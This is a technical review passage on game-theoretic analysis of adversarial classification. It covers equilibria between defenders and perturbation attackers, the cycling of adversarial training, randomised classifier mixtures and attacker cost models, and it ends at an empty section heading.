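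The gains were small on TREC 2007, whose messages cover only about three months, which gave spammers little time to adapt. The gains also shrank as the training sample grew. One of the solvers took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

The equilibrium attack looks plausible. At the equilibrium found by Nash logistic regression, the average spam message in the provider's mail gained 22.5 words and lost 31.2, while the average legitimate message gained only 0.7 and lost 1.0. Legitimate senders were also free to change their mail, but they had little reason to because the filter was already letting it through.

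### A zero-sum game with robust and non-robust features

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, return to an attacker with a budget and no interests except harming the defender. The attacker may add any vector δ(x, y) to an input, provided that it changes no feature by more than ε. The defender chooses the weights w. The attacker's payoff, which the defender tries to minimise, is

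E( max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ(x, y))) ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The second term penalizes large weights.

Feature i is assumed to have mean μ_i in class +1 and −μ_i in class −1, and the features are assumed to be independent given the label. A feature is called non-robust if |μ_i| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then move its class means together or past each other. All other features are called robust. The definition uses only the means, so a feature with means 2.1ε apart counts as robust even if the attacker can make its two distributions overlap almost completely.

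The game has a pure equilibrium, which the proof constructs. The attacker moves every robust feature by the full ε towards the other class, and moves every non-robust feature just far enough to make its mean zero in both classes. The non-robust features then add only noise to the score. Because the hinge loss is convex, this noise can't lower the expected loss, and any weight on these features adds to the penalty. The defender's best response therefore gives them no weight, and the attacker then gains nothing by moving them differently. The attack on the robust features is already as harmful as possible, so neither side can gain by switching.

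Every equilibrium has the same classifier. In a zero-sum game, the classifiers from any two equilibria are both best responses to the same attack, and the penalty makes the best response to a given attack unique. So the classifier ignores non-robust features at every equilibrium, and Balcan and colleagues call it robust in this sense.

The attack has to move features that the classifier ignores, because otherwise the defender would start using them again. These moves don't change the classifier's output, so an attacker penalized for every perturbation would not make them. Balcan and colleagues cite this difference between the two attackers to explain why an earlier paper with a penalized attacker found no pure equilibrium.

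### Why alternating best responses can cycle

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the current classifier and retraining it on the perturbed inputs. If both steps run to completion, each player in turn plays a best response to the other. This process can stop at an equilibrium, but it may not reach one.

The most harmful perturbation for a linear classifier moves each feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score of the correct class. In this example, every input of class +1 is (1.5, 0.5), every input of class −1 is (−1.5, −0.5), ε = 1, and λ = 0.1. Only the first feature is robust. The table tracks the class +1 inputs; class −1 is the mirror image.

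| Round | Input after the attack | Retrained weights | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.5, 0.5), no attack | (0.6, 0.2) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.2, 0.6) | 1 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) | 1 |

In round 1 both weights are positive, so the attacker subtracts 1 from both features. The second feature now points to the wrong class, so the retrained classifier gives it a negative weight. In round 2 the attacker therefore adds 1 to the second feature. This makes the feature look like strong evidence for the right class, so retraining makes its weight positive again. The weights then alternate between (1, −1) and (0.2, 0.6).

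Both of these classifiers label the original inputs correctly, but the attacker can fool either one on every input. At the equilibrium, the attack moves (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0) and the defender uses the weights (2, 0). This classifier makes no errors under any allowed attack. Adversarial training never reaches it, and in this example even makes the initial classifier worse.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the same flip happens for every non-robust feature. A positive weight becomes zero or negative in the next round, and a negative weight becomes zero or positive. The weights could still converge if the flips shrank toward zero. To rule this out, they consider data with one feature that equals the label with probability p and many weak features whose means are less than ε/2. If there are enough weak features and λ is large enough, every round leaves a fixed share of the weight on them, so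 the weights never converge.

### Training that reaches the equilibrium

The remedy is to put the attacker's best response into the objective before minimising. For a linear classifier the worst perturbation lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The defender can then solve a single problem:

minimise over w: E( max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε‖w‖₁) ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

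Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training. It looks directly for the min-max classifier, which is also the equilibrium classifier because the game has an equilibrium. In the example, it gives (2, 0). But the method doesn't produce the equilibrium attack. The formula for the worst perturbation leaves features with zero weight unchanged, and a defender who trained on inputs perturbed this way would use those features again.

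The first experiment used artificial data with one feature that predicted the label correctly 70% of the time and 2,000 weak features with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. The attacker's budget was 0.02. Ordinary adversarial training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Optimal adversarial training produced one with 70% accuracy on both. No classifier could have done better than 70% under attack, because the attacker could make the weak features look identical in both classes. The experiment used λ = 0.01, which is far too small for the non-convergence theorem to apply, so the theorem's condition is probably much stronger than necessary.

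The second experiment used a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST. With a budget of 64/255 of the pixel range, optimal adversarial training reached about 80% accuracy under attack by the tenth round, compared with 20% for the ordinary method. At 96/255, the accuracies were about 50% and 0%, and at 128/255 both methods fell to 0%.

How much this matters in practice depends on how long the defender trains between attacks. The MNIST runs took five gradient steps per attack. With only one step, the two methods had similar accuracy under attack, but a second step lowered the ordinary method's accuracy by about ten percentage points. The first step after a new attack follows a gradient of the worst-case loss, as optimal adversarial training does, while later steps follow the loss under an attack that is already out of date. This explains the drop, which Balcan and colleagues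 call surprising. Adversarial training of neural networks often takes just one step before computing a new attack, as in the procedure of Meunier and colleagues. The result is therefore stronger evidence against training to completion between attacks than against adversarial training in general.

### What convex losses settle, and what they leave open

The hinge loss is convex in the weights. For convex losses, Meunier and colleagues use Ky Fan's minimax theorem to prove that there is no duality gap for deterministic classifiers. They represent an attack as the distribution of inputs it produces. The set of distributions the attacker can reach within the budget is convex and compact, and the expected loss is linear in the distribution, hence concave. The theorem's other conditions hold because the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters and the set of parameters is convex.

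The same argument applies to the game with robust and non-robust features if the data are bounded, since the penalty already keeps the defender from choosing very large weights. Because the payoff is convex in δ, the game does not meet the theorem's conditions when the attacker must pick one perturbation per input. It meets them once the attacker may pick a distribution over perturbations. The construction by Balcan and colleagues shows that the attacker does not need to randomise.

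Everything above concerns the hinge loss, but the game's original payoff was the error rate. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) shows that minimizing the hinge loss may not minimize the error rate. A surrogate loss is calibrated if, at each input, getting close to its minimum also means getting close to the minimum of the loss it replaces. The paper proves that no convex function of the score is calibrated for adversarial zero-one loss with linear classifiers.

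The problem arises at inputs with uncertain labels. Suppose an input has label +1 with probability 0.52, and the attacker can move it by up to 0.1. Suppose also that the weights have length 1, so the absolute value of the score is the distance to the boundary. Logistic loss is lowest at a score of ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. At that distance the attacker can cause an error whichever label is correct, so the adversarial loss is 1. Any score above 0.1 would reduce it to 0.48. Minimizing a convex loss pushes scores toward zero when the two labels are almost equally likely, and an attacker can exploit scores that close to zero.

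For these classifiers, the worst-case version of a convex loss is the same loss shifted along the score axis, so it is still convex and training on it does not avoid the problem. In one example, Bao and colleagues compared a shifted hinge loss with a shifted ramp loss, which is calibrated but not convex. The classifier trained with the hinge loss made fewer ordinary errors, but 10.4% of the inputs were close enough to its boundary for the attacker to move them across, compared with 1.2% for the ramp loss. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) extends the negative result to generalised linear models and a class of functions built from ReLU units.

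Bao and colleagues later published a correction withdrawing their claim that calibration always guarantees success over a whole data distribution. Their result about convex losses still holds, except that a convex loss can be calibrated if no input is almost equally likely to have either label. In the two-feature example every label is certain, and the equilibrium for the hinge loss is also an equilibrium for zero-one loss because the weights (2, 0) make no errors under any attack.

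## Attackers who pay for each perturbation: no pure equilibrium

The equilibrium for linear classifiers depended on perturbations that an attacker would not make if each one carried a penalty. In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) penalize the attacker for every perturbation and prove that the game then has no pure equilibrium, however small the penalty.

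The game has two classes and zero-one loss. The defender may choose any classifier that labels an input by the sign of a continuous function, and an input where the function is zero counts as an error. The attacker knows each input's label and may move the input by at most ε, where ε < 1.

### The equilibrium without a charge

Suppose the inputs are numbers, the two classes are equally likely, and ε = 0.5. Inputs in class +1 follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and inputs in class −1 follow one with mean −1 and the same standard deviation. Without an attack, the best classifier has its boundary at 0 and an error rate of 0.159.

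An attacker who faces no penalty for perturbing inputs can move every +1 input down by 0.5 and every −1 input up by 0.5. The means are then 0.5 and −0.5, but each class is still the more likely one on its own side of 0. The boundary at 0 therefore remains the defender's best response, with an error rate of 0.309. The attack already pushes every correctly classified input that can cross this boundary over it, so no other attack causes more errors, and the attack and the classifier form a pure equilibrium.

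Pinot and colleagues draw a picture of the same situation and call the equilibrium trivial and pathological. They object that the attacker has no reason to hold back. If the target were an autonomous car, such an attacker could alter every image the camera might receive on any trip. Most of the moves also cause no errors. In the illustration, only 15.0% of inputs go from correctly classified to misclassified. Another 15.9% were already misclassified, and 69.1% are still classified correctly after the move.

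### The attacker's best response to a known classifier

To make the attacker more economical, Pinot and colleagues subtract a penalty from its payoff:

payoff = error rate − λ × Ω

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and the budget ε still applies. The analysis covers two versions of Ω. The mass penalty is the share of inputs that the attacker moves. The norm penalty is the average distance the attacker moves an input, counting unmoved inputs as zero.

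Against a known classifier, the attacker can decide separately for each input. If the classifier already mislabels an input, the attacker gets the full payoff of 1 by leaving it alone. If an input is too far from the boundary to cross, moving it incurs a penalty and gains nothing. The attacker therefore moves only the correctly labelled inputs that can cross. Under the mass penalty, each of these yields 1 − λ, wherever it lands on the other side. Under the norm penalty, moving an input by a distance d yields 1 − λd, so the attacker moves it only to the nearest point of the boundary. Both yields are positive because λ and ε are below 1.

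The table compares three attacks on the boundary at 0 in the illustration. All three produce the same error rate, 0.309.

| Attack | Share moved | Average distance | Payoff, mass penalty | Payoff, norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move every input by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.309 − λ | 0.309 − 0.5λ |
| Move only inputs that can cross, by 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.309 − 0.15λ | 0.309 − 0.075λ |
| Move only inputs that can cross, to the boundary | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.309 − 0.15λ | 0.309 − 0.04λ |

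### Why the defender then relabels the strip

In a best response to an attack, the defender gives each region a label that is at least as common there after the attack as the other label, because otherwise relabelling the region would lower the error rate.

When the attacker plays a best response to any classifier, it moves every +1 input out of the strip on the positive side from which an input can cross the boundary. It leaves the −1 inputs there, because the classifier already mislabels them. The classifier then labels the strip +1 although it contains only −1 inputs, so the defender does better by relabelling it. Therefore no classifier and attack are best responses to each other, and there is no pure equilibrium under either penalty.

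In the illustration, suppose the attacker moves each input that can cross by exactly 0.5. This sorts the inputs near the boundary by class, leaving no +1 inputs between 0 and 0.5 and no −1 inputs between −0.5 and 0. A defender who knows about the attack can swap the labels in these two strips, and then misclassifies only +1 inputs below −0.5 and −1 inputs above 0.5. The error rate falls from 0.309 to 0.067, less than half the rate without any attack.

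Under the norm penalty, the inputs that cross pile up at 0, where no classifier can tell the two classes apart. Swapping the labels in the strips still lowers the error rate, but only to about 0.142.

The swapped classifier has boundaries at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and an attacker who responds to it can make it mislabel half of all inputs. As with the linear classifiers, alternating best responses can leave the defender worse off than at the start.

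### When the argument fails

The proof requires some −1 inputs in the strip. Pinot and colleagues ensure this by assuming that both classes can occur anywhere in the input space. Without this assumption, a pure equilibrium can exist. For example, if the classes are more than 2ε apart, some classifier makes no errors under any attack, so the attacker does best by leaving every input in place.

The proof also requires the classifier to have a decision boundary. If one class is more likely than the other at every input, the defender can always predict that class. No perturbation can then change the prediction, so the attacker leaves every input unchanged and neither player can improve. This is a pure equilibrium, so the theorem needs an exception for this case.

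A penalty can destroy an equilibrium even when the classes do not overlap. In the threshold game with four inputs, the equilibrium attack moved the input at 0.3 to −0.2, although the threshold of −0.3 classifies it correctly in both places. An attacker penalized for each move would leave it at 0.3. The defender could then set the threshold to 0.2 and make no errors.

The upper limit on λ matters only for the mass penalty. At λ = 1, the penalty for moving an input equals the gain, so the attacker does no better than by doing nothing, and doing nothing forms a pure equilibrium with the best classifier for clean data. Under the norm penalty, the attacker always gains by moving inputs that are close enough to the boundary, so the argument works for any positive λ.

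With a small λ, the game comes close to having a pure equilibrium. In the illustration, with the mass penalty and λ = 0.01, moving every input gives the attacker 0.299 against the boundary at 0, and the best attack on that boundary gives 0.307. The defender cannot gain by switching, and the attacker can gain less than 0.01. More generally, if the game without a penalty has a pure equilibrium, the duality gap with the mass penalty is at most λ. The old equilibrium classifier still keeps the attacker's payoff at or below its old value, and the penalty lowers the payoff of the old equilibrium attack by at most λ.

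Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic defence can withstand every attack and that adversarial training will never achieve a perfect defence. Their theorem shows that retraining against one attack makes a different attack optimal, but it doesn't rule out a best deterministic classifier, because a classifier can have the lowest possible adversarial risk without being part of an equilibrium. They also infer that an attack meant to work on every classifier does worse than one tailored to its target.

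### A mixture that beats any single classifier

Their other theorem is about a defender who randomises. Start with any deterministic classifier h₁, let a be a best response to it, and let h₂ be the defender's best response to a. For each input, the defender uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α. The attacker knows α but not the outcome of the draw. Under the mass penalty, the attacker's best payoff against this mixture is lower than against h₁ alone for every α in the range

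max(λ, 1 − λ) < α < 1

The proof compares the two payoffs region by region. The classifiers h₁ and h₂ disagree only in the two strips next to the boundary of h₁. The table shows what the attacker can get from a +1 input, and the case of −1 inputs is symmetric.

| Where the +1 input starts | Payoff against h₁ | Payoff against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Positive side, beyond the strip | 0 | at most the larger of 0 and 1 − α − λ |
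| Positive strip | 1 − λ | at most the larger of 1 − α and 1 − λ |
| Negative strip | 1 | at most the larger of α and 1 − λ |
| Negative side, beyond the strip | 1 | 1 |

The mixture does give the attacker a new opportunity, because an input that could not reach the old boundary may be able to enter the positive strip, where h₂ outputs −1. The attack succeeds only with probability 1 − α and incurs a penalty of λ, so it isn't worthwhile if α is above 1 − λ.

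Inputs that start in the positive strip are now misclassified with probability 1 − α even if the attacker doesn't move them. This probability is no more than the old payoff of 1 − λ as long as α is at least λ.

The defender gains in the negative strip. There h₁ mislabels every +1 input, whereas h₂ labels them correctly, so the attacker's payoff falls from 1 to α. Both classes occur everywhere, so the strip contains some of these inputs and the total is strictly lower. (In the published proof, h₂ relabels only one of the two strips, but the comparison works in the same way.)

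The norm penalty needs one more step, because the attacker could move an input from just beyond the strip into it with almost no penalty. Pinot and colleagues therefore make h₂ agree with h₁ on a margin of width δ at the outer edge of the strip. Moving such an input into the relabelled part then incurs a penalty of at least λδ, and the range of α becomes max(1 − λδ, λ(ε − δ)) < α < 1. With λ = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, α must exceed 0.875.

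The next table applies the mass-penalty theorem to the illustration. Here h₁ has its boundary at 0 and h₂ swaps the labels in both strips.

| λ | α | Best payoff against h₁ | Best payoff against the mixture | Error rate of the mixture under that attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.294 | 0.272 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.234 | 0.185 | 0.260 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.174 | 0.164 | 0.299 |

The last column matters because a real defender wants fewer errors and gains nothing when the attacker incurs a larger penalty. With h₁ alone, the error rate under attack is 0.309 in every row, so the mixture also lowers the error rate.

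The benefit is greatest when the cost of attacking is moderate. As λ approaches 0 or 1, the range for α narrows towards 1 and the improvement disappears. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a game where the attacker pays to corrupt training data and the defender pays for protection. The attacker always attacks if attacking is profitable even against a defence, and never attacks if the cost exceeds any possible gain. If attacking is profitable only against an undefended system and protection costs little enough, both sides randomise and the attacker's expected payoff is zero.

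Pinot and colleagues also built two-network mixtures, which withstood attacks on photographs better than a single adversarially trained network.

### An equilibrium in which only the defender randomises

The theorem about mixtures gives a mixture that improves on a given classifier, but it does not identify the best one. Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both players may randomise. In *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) proved that it does for a broad family of costs, which includes both penalties combined with a budget. In their game, the defender may assign each input a probability for each label, and the attacker may send inputs from one place to several destinations.

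In the illustration with the norm penalty and λ = 0.5, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to draw a threshold uniformly at random between −1 and 1 for each input. Moving a +1 input down by a distance d within this interval raises the probability of an error by d/2 but also adds a penalty of d/2, so the attacker never gains by moving an input. The attacker's payoff is 0.195, compared with 0.289 against a fixed threshold at 0.

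In equilibrium, the attacker moves only inputs between −1 and 1. It shifts those from class +1 down and those from class −1 up, none by more than about 0.36, until both classes have the same distribution on the interval. No classifier can then do better than guess there. The error rate is at least 0.261, and after subtracting a penalty of 0.066, the attacker again gets 0.195.

This attack is deterministic because it moves each input to a single point, and it keeps the inputs of each class in their original order. Although the game has no pure equilibrium, only the defender has to randomise, and the attacker could publish the attack in advance without losing anything.

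This is not special to the illustration. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) prove that the distribution of inputs after an optimal attack is unique for a family of costs that includes (d/ε)^p for any p above 1, where d is the distance moved. They assume that each class has a probability density and that its inputs form one connected region. By a standard theorem of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, the lowest-cost way to reach that distribution is a deterministic map. The result doesn't cover the mass penalty, which applies in full to even the smallest move.

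### Is the equilibrium without costs trivial?

Pinot and colleagues are right that the equilibrium depends on perturbations that cause no errors, and that any penalty on perturbations removes the equilibrium. But these perturbations help the attacker by keeping the defender from relabelling the strips. Without them, the attack in the illustration would produce an error rate of 0.067 instead of 0.309.

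Pydi and Jog prove that such an equilibrium also exists for any two-class data in Euclidean space, not just bell curves, when the attacker is limited only by a budget and the defender may use any decision region with a well-defined volume. They point out that the non-existence result depends on replacing the usual attacker with a "regularized" one. Meunier and colleagues, including Pinot, later wrote that the earlier findings depended on how one defines the attacker, and returned to an attacker without a penalty.

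Studying that attacker is useful in practice even if no real one behaves like it. A classifier's adversarial risk is an upper limit on the errors that any attacker with the same budget can cause, whatever penalty the attacker incurs for each perturbation. A defender can use this limit as a guarantee without knowing the penalty. "Trivial" is therefore too dismissive, although it is reasonable to object that the attacker doesn't describe real ones.

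### Which costs real attackers face

Pinot and colleagues justify the mass penalty by the limited number of queries an attacker can send to the classifier. But the number of altered inputs is a poor measure of queries, because an attacker may need many queries to find one successful image, or none if they have a copy of the model. The mass penalty better describes an attacker who risks detection with every altered input.

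The norm penalty suits attackers whose larger changes are easier to notice or more likely to spoil the message. A widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner searches for small perturbations in this way. In practice, as Pinot and colleagues note, the two penalties often lead to similar attacks, because the nearest point on a complicated boundary is hard to find exactly and the attacker has to accept one slightly beyond it. For text, *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) suggests there may be better measures than the distance between two messages' numerical representations.

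Neither penalty describes every attack. Kim and Kwon mention stickers that fool systems for recognising stop signs. The attacker pays for such a sticker once, but it alters every image of the sign that any car records. A charge per image would greatly overstate the cost, so the attacker without costs may be the more realistic model here.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) treats a budget as a cost that is zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it. This jump in cost can make the risk jump too. García Trillos and colleagues give the example of two equally likely classes, each concentrated at a single point, exactly 2ε apart. If the attacker may move inputs by exactly ε, both classes can meet at the midpoint and the lowest achievable risk is 1/2. If every move must be shorter than ε, the lowest achievable risk is 0. The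 cost (d/ε)^p, where d is the distance moved, has no such jump. An attack gains at most 1, so the attacker never benefits from moving an input further than ε, where the cost exceeds 1. Shorter moves also have a cost, but it falls towards zero as p grows, so the cost function approaches the budget.

A penalty on distance does not by itself rule out a pure equilibrium. The spam-filter game had one, although its senders were also penalized for distance. Under the senders' logistic loss, lowering a message's score a little helped them a little, even if the filter still blocked the message. Under zero-one loss, an attacker gains nothing from a move that falls short of the boundary. An attacker penalized for distance therefore leaves an input in place unless it can move it across the boundary, and the defender can exploit the empty strip.

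## Two classifiers and three data points: why both sides randomise

In the game with penalties, only the defender had to randomise. If attacks carry no penalty but the defender has few classifiers to choose from, both sides may have to randomise. Meunier and colleagues show this with three points on a line. Half of the inputs are at 0 and have the label −1. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter are at 1, and these all have the label +1. The attacker can move each input by at most 1.

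The defender has two classifiers. The left classifier assigns +1 to inputs below −1/2 and −1 to all others. The right classifier assigns +1 to inputs above 1/2 and −1 to all others. Each one mislabels the +1 inputs on the other side, so its error rate is 1/4 without an attack.

### The payoff table

The attacker can move every input labelled +1 to the point 0, where both classifiers answer −1, and this alone produces an error rate of 1/2. Inputs labelled −1 are harder to attack because no point fools both classifiers. Moving them to the point −1 fools only the left classifier, and moving them to 1 fools only the right one. The table gives the total error rate.

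| | Left classifier | Right classifier |
|---|---|---|
| −1 inputs move to −1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| −1 inputs move to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

An attacker who commits to one row gets an error rate of 1/2, because the defender then picks the classifier that this row's attack does not fool. A defender who commits to one classifier has an error rate of 1. Because of this gap of 1/2, the game has no pure equilibrium. It is matching pennies with different payoffs, since the attacker wants to choose the same side as the defender.

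Suppose the defender uses the left classifier with probability p and the attacker moves the −1 inputs left with probability q. The error rate is then

1/2 + 1/2 × ( pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) )

When p = 1/2, the error rate is 3/4 for every q, and when q = 1/2, it is 3/4 for every p. So p = q = 1/2 is a mixed equilibrium. If the defender used the left classifier 60% of the time, the attacker would always go left and raise the error rate to 0.8.

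Mixing does not help without an attack, because a mixture's ordinary error rate is just the average of its classifiers' error rates. Under attack, the adversarial risk of a mixture is

E( max over x′ within ε of x of the average loss at x′ )

where the average is over the draw of the classifier, whose outcome the attacker again cannot see in advance. Each classifier alone has a loss of 1 on a −1 input under attack, but the equal mixture never has an average loss above 1/2, because the two classifiers fail in different places. (A defender with more classifiers could do better on the same data, as the next section explains.)

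The attacker needs to randomise only because all the −1 inputs are at the same point. Suppose half of them were at −0.1 and half at 0.1. The attacker could move the first group to −1 and the second to 1, and either classifier would have an error rate of 3/4. The attacker could publish this deterministic attack without losing anything. The defender would still have to randomise, because an attacker that knows which classifier it faces can still fool it on every input.

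### The set of distributions an attacker can reach

To extend the example to any data and any set of classifiers, Meunier and colleagues describe an attack in the same way as for convex losses, by the distribution Q of labelled inputs that it produces. The attacker can reach Q if there is a joint distribution of original pairs (x, y) and perturbed pairs (x′, y′) with three properties:

- The original pairs follow the data distribution.
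- The perturbed pairs follow Q.
- With probability 1, y′ = y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

This set is convex. If one attack produces Q₁ and another produces Q₂, an attacker who tosses a coin to choose between them produces the average of Q₁ and Q₂. In the three-point example, a deterministic attack must put the whole −1 class at one point, so the deterministic attacks alone do not form a convex set.

The set is also compact, meaning that every sequence of reachable distributions has a subsequence that converges to a reachable one. (Distributions converge here if the average of every bounded continuous function converges.) Almost all of the data lies in some compact region, and no input moves further than ε, so almost all of the perturbed data lies in a slightly larger compact region. By Prokhorov's theorem, some subsequence therefore converges. Its limit is reachable because a limit of moves no longer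 than ε is also no longer than ε. This last step would fail if every move had to be strictly shorter than ε.

On the attacker's side, the existence theorem requires only a convex and compact set. It therefore also covers attackers with other limits that give such a set, for example a limit on the average distance over all inputs instead of on the distance for each input.

### Why the gap is zero

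The loss must lie between 0 and a fixed number M, and it must satisfy the condition on jumps that guarantees an exact best response to a known classifier. Zero-one loss meets both requirements for neural networks with continuous activation functions if ties count as errors.

Like the proof for convex losses, this proof uses Ky Fan's minimax theorem, and the attacker's side of the argument is the same. On the defender's side, the mixtures over any set of classifiers form a convex set, and the expected loss is linear in the mixture and therefore convex.

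Unlike Sion's theorem, Fan's theorem does not restrict how the loss can jump as the minimiser's choice changes. This helps because counting ties as errors violates Sion's restriction. The classifiers may also have any parameters, and the loss need not be convex or even continuous in them.

The lowest adversarial risk of any mixture equals the highest error rate that a fixed attack can guarantee, if the attack may be randomised. In the example, both are 3/4. The best single classifier may have a higher adversarial risk, as it does here.

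### When the defender has no best mixture

The attacker always has an optimal strategy because its set of strategies is compact. The defender has an optimal strategy if the set of classifier parameters is compact and the loss takes the lower value wherever it jumps as the parameters change. Otherwise the equilibrium may be only approximate.

Without compactness, a best classifier may not exist. Suppose there is a single +1 input at x = 2, with ε = 1, and the classifier has one weight w and loss 1/(1 + e^(wx)). The attacker moves the input to 1, where the loss is 1/(1 + e^w). Increasing w always lowers this loss, but never to zero. If w could not exceed 10, the best choice would be 10.

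With zero-one loss, the defender may have no optimal strategy even if the parameters form a compact set. Suppose the −1 inputs are spread evenly between −2 and −1, the +1 inputs are all at 1, the two classes are equally likely, and ε = 1. The defender chooses a threshold t between −1 and 0. The attacker can push the −1 inputs up as far as 0 and the +1 inputs down to 0. With t = −0.1 the adversarial risk is 0.05, and it falls towards zero as t approaches 0. But at t = 0 the attacker can move every +1 input onto the threshold, and the risk jumps to 1/2. Mixing thresholds does not bring the risk to exactly zero either.

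Neither problem arises with a finite base set. The adversarial risk is then a continuous function of the mixing probabilities, which form a compact set, so the defender has a best mixture and the equilibrium is exact.

### Finite games and linear programmes

If both players have finitely many strategies, von Neumann's theorem already guarantees a mixed equilibrium in a zero-sum game, and a linear programme finds it. John Nash later proved that finite games that are not zero-sum have a mixed equilibrium too. For the two classifiers above, the defender chooses probabilities p₁ and p₂ that sum to 1 and minimises v, subject to

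p₁ + p₂/2 ≤ v and p₁/2 + p₂ ≤ v

The solution is p₁ = p₂ = 1/2 and v = 3/4.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) solve a finite game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. Each user of a system is either an attacker or an ordinary user. The attacker picks a behaviour, receives its reward even if caught, and incurs a penalty if the defender flags it. The defender gains from catching attackers and loses from false alarms. The game is not zero-sum, because false alarms don't affect the attacker's payoff. However, the defender's loss from false alarms does not depend on what the attacker does, so counting this loss as a gain for the attacker leaves the attacker's best responses unchanged. The resulting game is zero-sum and can be solved with a linear programme.

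With n behaviours there are 2ⁿ possible classifiers, but Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs only n + 1 of them. Each one flags every behaviour whose reward to the attacker is at or above some threshold. For 20 behaviours, this reduces about a million classifiers to 21.

Suppose a mild attack has a reward of 1 and a strong attack a reward of 2. The attacker's penalty for being caught is 4, and the defender loses 6 for each false alarm. Attackers and ordinary users are equally common, and 20% of ordinary users look like strong attackers, while the rest look like mild ones. At equilibrium, the defender flags strong behaviour with probability 1/4 and never flags mild behaviour. The strong attack then yields 2 − 4/4 = 1, the same as the mild attack. The attacker uses the strong attack with probability 0.3. By flagging strong behaviour, the defender gains 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 per attacker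 and loses 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 per ordinary user, so the defender is willing to randomise. Dritsoula and colleagues note that most cases of interest have no pure equilibrium, because a player who knows the other's choice can either evade detection or guarantee it.

A finite table can also approximate an infinite game. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) list several attacks and defences and solve the resulting table by linear programming. The solution protects the defender only against the listed attacks, so an attacker with a better attack could cause more errors than the table predicts.

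Some games have payoff tables too large to write out. *Adversarial Structured Prediction for Multivariate Measures* (2017) describes a prediction game whose table has about 10³¹ entries and solves it with the double oracle method. The method starts with a few strategies for each player and finds the equilibrium of that small game. It then adds each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, solves the game again, and stops when no new strategy helps either player. In the three-point game, it would start with one classifier and one attack, add the other classifier and the other attack, and stop with each player choosing between its two strategies with equal probability. If the players only alternated best responses, they would keep switching strategies forever.

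### Computing the best mixture with an attack oracle

Meunier and colleagues propose a subgradient method for a finite base set of L classifiers. It relies on an oracle that returns a best attack on the current mixture. In each round, the method measures every classifier's error rate under that attack, subtracts a multiple of that rate from the classifier's weight, and replaces the resulting weights with the nearest set of valid probabilities.

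In the three-point game, suppose the weights are 0.9 for the left classifier and 0.1 for the right one, and the step size is 0.4. The best attack goes left, so the error rates are 1 and 1/2. The defender subtracts 0.4 times each error rate from the weights, which gives 0.5 and −0.1, and then moves to the nearest valid probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. After three more rounds the weights are equal, and the adversarial risk has fallen from 0.95 to 0.75. The next step would overshoot, so the defender keeps the best mixture found so far.

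After T rounds, the adversarial risk of the best mixture exceeds the optimum by at most

2δ + 2M√L / √T

Here δ is the oracle's error, the largest difference for any classifier between its expected loss under the attack the oracle returns and its loss under an exact best attack. The second term shrinks slowly, taking 400,000 rounds to reach 0.01 with zero-one loss and ten classifiers. The first term does not shrink, however long the method runs.

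The earlier *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) reduces each classifier's weight by multiplying instead of subtracting, using a factor that depends on the classifier's loss under the latest attack. The average of the weights over all rounds is a near-optimal defence, and a random choice among the attacks from all rounds is a near-optimal attack. With L classifiers, the number of rounds needed for an error of δ grows like ln L / δ², so adding classifiers increases it much less than in the bound above.

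Perdomo and Singer solve a separate game for each input. This is a restriction if the defender has to use the same mixture for all inputs, although they describe it as none. Suppose the attacker can fool only the first classifier on one input and only the second on another. In the separate games, the attacker can't guarantee any errors, so leaving both inputs unchanged is optimal. Against a shared mixture, attacking both inputs guarantees an error rate of 1/2. The same updates can find the shared mixture if the losses are averaged over the whole data set.

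Both methods depend on the oracle, and finding a best attack on a mixture is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. Meunier and colleagues explain this with an input at the origin and many linear classifiers whose boundaries pass through it. The attacker needs a direction that lies on the wrong side of as many boundaries as possible. This is the same problem as finding a linear classifier with the fewest errors on a data set, which is NP-hard. Perdomo and Singer give an oracle that runs in polynomial time when the number of linear classifiers is fixed. The boundaries divide the space into regions where each classifier's answer stays the same, and the oracle checks every region the attacker can reach.

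For neural networks, the usual substitute is a gradient attack on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) warns that raising this loss does not guarantee more classification errors. A gradient attack may therefore have a large δ, which the defender cannot easily measure.

### Replacing the best attack with a random one

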